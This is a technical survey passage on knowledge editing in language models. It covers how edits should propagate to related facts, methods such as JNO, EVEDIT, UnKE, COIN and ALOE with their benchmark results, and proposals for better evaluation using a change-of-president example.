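Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that such questions often have no agreed answer. They compare editing to belief revision, the study of how a rational agent should fit new information into existing beliefs. Philosophers have no single accepted theory of belief revision. Suppose a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, so a benchmark has no correct answer for Obama's nationality after the edit.

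Other consequences are a matter of degree. Learning that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate should change a model's estimate of how likely it is to be venomous, but experts may disagree about how much. The right response also depends on what the model believed before, so two models could reasonably respond differently to the same edit. Edits also usually come without a source or context, so "The Space Needle is in London" could mean that the building has moved, correct an error, or be a falsehood that the model should reject.

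Requiring the edited model to be coherent rules out some results but leaves more than one. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out that an edit is imposed from outside and isn't the model's response to evidence. They conclude that norms for revising beliefs over time don't yet apply to language models. Norms of coherence do apply to the resulting state, at least in models trained to be truthful. Such a model shouldn't hold both that Miller won the award and that he didn't. But it could coherently hold that Miller won and the Bulls reached the finals, or that Miller won and the Bulls didn't reach them.

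To get exact answers, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world. They trained a model with 83 million parameters on text in which some facts made others more likely. For example, a person's education affected their probable occupation, and their birthplace affected their probable citizenship. A separate Bayesian model then calculated the right probability for each affected answer:

$$P(\text{occupation}) = \sum_{\text{school}} P(\text{occupation} \mid \text{school})\,P(\text{school}).$$

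Suppose an edit makes it 95% likely that a woman attended a certain university, where 80% of former students are politicians. If the figure for her only other possible school is 20%, the probability that she is a politician should be $0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.77$.

The researchers edited the model by fine-tuning a rank-one change to its MLP output matrices. The edited model gave every edited answer correctly, and its answers about other subjects hardly changed. But when an edit should have changed another answer about the same subject, the model gave the correct answer only 1% of the time. The study used a small model and a single editing method. The model handled statements joined by "and" or "or" as badly before the edits as after, so editing did not cause all of its incoherence.

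The right answer also depends on the test. When an edit changes a footballer's birthplace, FINE-KED, the benchmark of same-subject facts, counts any resulting change in his citizenship as an error. In the artificial world, his citizenship might need to change as well. A benchmark therefore needs to specify which facts it treats as evidence for others.

### Grouping facts that change together

A modest alternative to editing a single triple is to edit everything that changes about one subject at once. Duan and colleagues write such a request as $(s, R, O)$, where $R$ is a set of relations and $O$ contains the new object for each. This drops the assumption that an editor can write a subject's facts one at a time, but still treats different subjects as separate.

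The evidence for grouping is good, since searching for one shared value roughly doubled MEMIT's success with 100 facts about John Smith. But the request lists only the relations that should change, so it doesn't protect the subject's other facts.

A rule groups facts by content instead of by subject. Wang and colleagues treat a rule's formula, description and worked example as one unit. They don't assume that a single edit changes every form of the rule, but they still assume that each form has its own range of layers. Averaged over four models, their method beat the best earlier editor by 50.2 points on understanding the new rule and by 13.9 points on applying it to particular cases. Most of the gain in consistency came from editing every form, so choosing what to edit together may matter more than the theory of how the model stores it.

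### Listing what must change and what must stay

In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attach to each edit a list of related facts that must change, with their new objects, and a list of facts that must stay. If an athlete changes teams, for example, facts that depend on the team go on the first list and the athlete's nationality goes on the second.

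They first measured how five existing editors affected both kinds of fact in GPT-J. On average, the edited models gave the new answer for 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but lost the right answer for 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit had the second-best score for necessary changes (66.8%) but lost the largest share of facts that should have stayed the same (71.2%), so doing well on one measure doesn't imply doing well on the other.

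Their own method, JNO, searches for the values of the edited fact and all the facts that must change together. It minimises

$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^* \mid v_i) + \alpha\sum_i (1+d_i)\|v_i - Wk_i\|^2 + \beta\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}\|v_i-v_j\|^2.$$

The first sum rewards making the new objects more likely. The sum with $\alpha$ is a preservation penalty on large changes to a value. It is stronger when $d_i$ is high, meaning that the fact's key points in nearly the same direction as the key of a fact that must stay. The sum with $\beta$ is a coordination penalty that keeps two values close when their keys are close, because a matrix can't easily return very different values for similar keys. If the search doesn't make the new objects likely enough, JNO does not make the edit.

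The table shows results for LLaMA3 8B on RippleEdits, with an average over three tests of facts that should change and two tests of facts that should stay the same.

| Method | Edited facts | Facts that should change | Facts that should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 99.2% | 55.4% | 48.6% |
| JNO | 96.2% | 67.9% | 68.1% |
| JNO without preservation penalty | 94.8% | 66.2% | 50.4% |
| JNO without coordination penalty | 95.0% | 57.1% | 63.7% |
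| JNO without refusals | 98.9% | 62.2% | 61.9% |

AlphaEdit received the same neighbouring facts, so extra information doesn't explain JNO's advantage. Each penalty mainly helps with the list it was designed for. JNO refused only 3.7% of the edits, and refusing them raised both averages by about six points. The edits were made in sequence, so a few bad ones may have caused much of the damage.

This formulation drops the assumption that the consequences of an edit will follow automatically. It still represents every neighbour as a triple and writes keys and values into MLPs. It also depends on the quality of the lists, and when Huang and colleagues checked lists for 600 edits, about 10% contained an invalid or conflicting entry. Every fact has to go on one list or the other, which leaves no place for a question like whether the Bulls still reached the finals.

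### Describing the event

In *EVEDIT*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) trace the uncertainty to requests that don't specify which existing facts the editor holds fixed. They call these facts the "deduction anchor". Together, the edit and the anchor determine the "editing boundary", which is everything that should be true afterwards because of the edit.

Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Tokyo. If the editor holds nothing else fixed, only rewordings of the edit follow from it. If the editor keeps every fact that doesn't by itself contradict the edit, the model retains both "Tokyo is in Japan" and "the Eiffel Tower is in France", which can't both be true after the move. Liu and colleagues prove general versions of these two results in formal logic, where a contradiction implies every statement.

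Language models don't draw every conclusion from what they store, so a contradiction is unlikely to have such drastic effects. Liu and colleagues did find a milder effect. When a prompt placed a city near another city in a different country, models gave a lower probability to their preferred answer about the first city's country.

Their remedy is to describe an event that would make the new fact true. They had GPT-3.5 write an event for each edit, along with five questions. For at least one question, the correct answer is "I don't know" because the event does not settle it. To use existing editors, they split each event into triples. Their own method, Self-Edit, has the model write questions about the event and answer them using its description. It then fine-tunes the model to restate the event before answering.

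The table shows how consistent LLaMA2-7B-chat's answers were with the event, on a scale from 0 to 1, for questions that the event settles.

| Method | Consistency after one event |
|---|---|
| None | 0.347 |
| ROME | 0.344 |
| MEMIT | 0.342 |
| GRACE | 0.441 |
| Self-Edit | 0.523 |
| Event in the prompt | 0.739 |

ROME and MEMIT had no measurable benefit. Self-Edit did better and remained effective as the number of events grew. With 59 events, it scored 0.523, compared with 0.495 for putting all the descriptions in the prompt. But Self-Edit answered "I don't know" to only 32% of the questions that the event left open, and only 30% of its "I don't know" answers were correct.

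Describing an edit as an event avoids the assumption that a triple alone determines what else should change, and Self-Edit doesn't require knowing where the model stores the fact. The approach still assumes that the description and the model's existing knowledge clearly determine which facts should change. In this benchmark GPT-3.5 decided which ones should, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-3.5.

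### Editing a whole passage

In *Everything Is Editable*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024) replace the triple with a question and a long free-form answer, such as an account of a politician's career. They argue that such knowledge is spread over many layers, because when they used MEMIT to edit five consecutive layers, the choice of starting layer made little difference for either triples or passages. Like the earlier comparison of causal tracing with editing, this shows that edits work in many layers, but not that the original knowledge was stored in all of them.

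UnKE finds a vector that, when placed at the last token of the question, leads the model to produce the whole passage. It then trains one entire layer, including attention, to output that vector, while preserving the layer's outputs for the question's earlier tokens and for samples of ordinary text. UnKE drops the assumptions that a fact is stored in an MLP and is retrieved through the subject's name, but it still assumes that one vector at one position can encode the whole passage.

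The subject's name matters for the older methods. When Deng and colleagues made ROME write at the end of the question instead of at the subject, its success on triples fell from 77.9% to 44.1%. UnKE reached 94.3% without locating the subject.

After UnKE edited passages into Llama2-7B-chat, the model's answers overlapped with the target text by 98.7% for the original question and 77.7% for a reworded one, compared with 41.0% and 38.8% for MEMIT. But the model was evidently much better at reciting a passage than at using the facts in it. It scored only 42.5% on questions about individual facts, compared with 94.6% when the passage was in the prompt.

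In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this gap by asking about facts in the order they appeared in the text. After ordinary training on the passage, scores for later facts were up to 56% lower than for the first. When the researchers put the preceding text back into the prompt, after checking that it didn't contain the answer, the probability of the right answer almost recovered, so the facts had not disappeared.

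They call this context reliance. During training, the model predicts each fact from all the text before it, so it may learn to associate "won the 2022 World Cup" with a preceding sentence about Lionel Messi's birth as well as with his name. If a later question includes his name but not that sentence, the model may fail to recall the fact. Their proof covers only a simplified transformer and one training step, but the experiment with restored text supports the same explanation in full-sized models.

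Obvious remedies did not work well. Splitting the passage into sentences slightly helped later facts but harmed earlier ones, perhaps because pronouns lost their referents. Training on paraphrases lowered scores at every position. Zhou and colleagues' method, COIN, adds a penalty for the difference between the model's predictions from the full preceding text and from only the last few tokens:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P[\,\cdot \mid \text{full text so far}] \,\|\, P[\,\cdot \mid \text{last } k \text{ tokens}]\right).$$

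In one comparison, this reduced the drop between early and late facts from 41.8% to 22.9%. The table shows the word overlap between Llama3-8B's answers and the correct ones for questions about single facts in UnKE's own benchmark.

| Method | Word overlap |
|---|---|
| None | 17.5% |
| UnKE | 17.1% |
| AlphaEdit, on triples taken from the passage | 31.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the passage | 36.0% |
| COIN | 44.5% |

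By this measure, UnKE brought no improvement, and even breaking the passage into triples worked better. An editor can't assume that a model edited with a passage will be able to use each of its facts separately, even though a passage may be a natural way to state the request. Zhou and colleagues also found that COIN scored 75.9% on MQuAKE's chained questions, against 42.0% for ROME.

### What to write and where it should apply

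Whatever the unit of editing, an editor has to decide what to add and when the addition should take effect. *ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) calls these the write problem and the address problem. In ROME's formula, $v - Wk$ is the write and $C^{-1}k$ serves as the address. But ROME calculates that address from the subject's key and general text, without learning which questions the edit should cover.

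ALOE gives each edit its own address $a_i$ and its own write $u_i$, and adds them to an MLP's output matrix:

$$F(h) = Wh + \sum_i u_i\,\phi\left(\alpha_i(a_i^{\top}\bar h - \tau_i)\right).$$

Here $\bar h$ is the vector entering the matrix, scaled to length one. The function $\phi$ is a gate that rises from 0 to 1, with values below about 0.001 set to exactly zero. If $\tau_i = 0.7$ and $\alpha_i = 40$, a match of 0.8 opens the gate to about 0.98, while a match of 0.5 leaves it completely closed. In ROME, by contrast, a partial overlap always causes a partial change.

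Li and colleagues train the addresses so that rewordings of a request open the gate, while unrelated prompts and questions about another relation of the same subject do not. In a test on new subjects, the learned addresses picked the right relation over other relations of the same subject in 85.8% of cases, compared with only 31.2% for raw activations. The activations evidently contain enough information to distinguish different questions about the same subject, but an editor has to be trained to use it.

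Across three benchmarks and three models with seven or eight billion parameters, ALOE installed 95.5% to 99.9% of the edits and left 98.1% to 100% of out-of-scope answers unchanged, but the edited models answered only 21.7% to 47.2% of reworded questions correctly. With AlphaEdit, Llama 3.1 8B answered 80% to 90% of reworded questions correctly, but only 33% to 58% of its out-of-scope answers stayed unchanged.

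The gates help explain ALOE's failures. On average they opened to 0.86 for original requests but only 0.057 for rewordings, so the new fact was not applied to most rewordings. These are address failures. A write failure occurs when the gate opens but the model still gives the wrong answer.

ALOE gives each edit its own storage by adding a new pair of vectors, so its preservation scores are little evidence of whether the original model stored facts separately. A consequence of an edit, unlike a rewording, needs a different write. For example, widening the address of an edit about the president to cover questions about the first lady would insert the president's name into the answers.

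### A new president in three formulations

Suppose a model trained before 2025 names Joe Biden as president of the United States, and an editor wants to update it. The triple for this edit is (United States, president, Joe Biden → Donald Trump).

| Question | Answer after the edit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the first lady? | Melania Trump | Must change |
| Who is commander-in-chief? | Donald Trump | Must change |
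| What is the capital? | Washington, D.C. | Must stay |
| What is the currency? | The US dollar | Must stay |
| Who is Joe Biden's wife? | Jill Biden | Must stay |
| Who is the vice-president? | Not settled by the triple | Unclear |
| Who was president in 2023? | Not settled by the triple | Unclear |

The answer to the question about 2023 is unclear because the triple has no date. If the edit records a change in who holds the office, the answer is still Biden. If it corrects a mistake about who held the office all along, the answer may be Trump.

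An editing request can cover several relations of one subject, such as the president, vice-president and first lady of the United States, with a new object for each. After all the edits are made, the tests should check those three answers, then the capital and currency, which share the subject but aren't in the request. The tests should also include questions that start from another subject, such as which office Donald Trump holds, because the edit may work in only one direction.

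The neighbouring facts go on two lists. The first lady and commander-in-chief go on the list of facts to change, and the capital, currency and Biden's marriage go on the list to preserve. The tests should score the two lists separately and include facts that the editor never received. Otherwise, an editor could pass by writing each listed answer without affecting anything else. Unclear questions need a third list, which the evaluator leaves unscored until someone supplies more information.

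**As an event**, the request might read: "Donald Trump won the November 2024 election with JD Vance as his running mate and took office on January 20, 2025." This settles both unclear questions, since it implies that Vance is vice-president and that Biden was president in 2023. The first lady's identity also follows if the editor holds Trump's marriage fixed. But the description doesn't identify the new secretary of state, and the model's old answer may no longer be right. The tests therefore need some questions that combine the event with existing knowledge and some whose right answer is "I don't know". They should also ask about Vance without repeating the rest of the description, to check for context reliance.

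### Better tests for edits

Every statement of an editing task should include tests of other facts about the edited subject, because an edit is most likely to damage those. FINE-KED provides such tests, though evaluators should set aside pairs in which one fact is evidence for the other. Evaluators should also make several edits to one subject, as S²RKE does, and retest the first edit after the last.

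Evaluators should include chained questions where the edited fact is the first step and others where it is the second. They should also count old answers separately from other mistakes, since an old answer suggests a missed copy of the fact more than general damage.

To test whether the old answer can return, evaluators can mention it before the question, or ask directly whether it is correct. Hofweber and colleagues propose a measure of how strongly a model believes a statement:

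$$\text{credence} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

Here each probability covers all plain ways of agreeing or disagreeing. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, its credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. A model with a credence of 0.75 in both "Biden is the current president" and "Trump is the current president" is incoherent, because only one can be true and the two credences should add up to at most 1. An ordinary test would miss the incoherence if the model answered the open question with "Trump".

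An average over all these tests can hide a failed edit. In *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026), the unedited Llama 3 model averaged 0.518 on the ZSRE question-answering benchmark because it left every unrelated answer unchanged. The editing method GRACE averaged 0.519, even though it had hardly changed the model's answers to the edited questions.

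Real changes make better test cases than invented ones. Hase and colleagues note that almost all evaluations change true answers to false ones, although people mostly want editing to fix errors. Nobody can look up what else would be different if Reggie Miller had won the 1998 award. After a real change of president, there is a public record of which facts changed and which did not. Updates about recent events may not be typical of corrections to older mistakes, which people also want, but they require much less guesswork about what else should change.

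### Where a triple is enough

Researchers still state edits as triples partly because triples are easy to test. Jung and colleagues define the standard scores for a model $f$ and its edited version $f^*$: a direct or reworded question passes if $f^*(q) = o^*$, and an unrelated question passes if $f^*(q) = f(q)$. Scoring requires no judge or list of consequences, and nobody needs to know the right answers to the unrelated questions. Researchers have used these tests for years, as Guo and colleagues noted in October 2026, so they can compare new editors with old ones.

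Jung and colleagues used the three scores to compare nine editors on three datasets. Their own method, LightEdit, keeps the new facts outside the weights and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. It also lowers the probability of the old answer's first token. On ZSRE, it scored 95.4% on edited questions, 94.8% on rewordings and 99.7% on unrelated questions. Comparing editors this way would be much harder if each one needed its own lists or event descriptions.

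Researchers often score edits to larger units more loosely, such as by word overlap with a long answer. UnKE scored 98.7% by that measure but was weaker on short questions about single facts. Testing individual facts directly is therefore useful even when the requested edit is a passage or an event.

A triple is also an adequate request when the relation has one answer at a time, little else depends on it, and users will ask about it directly, as with an office's telephone number. It works well for changing a record in an external database if nothing else there depends on that record. Triples are a useful first check for any editor, since one that can't reliably change a telephone number is unlikely to manage a change of president.
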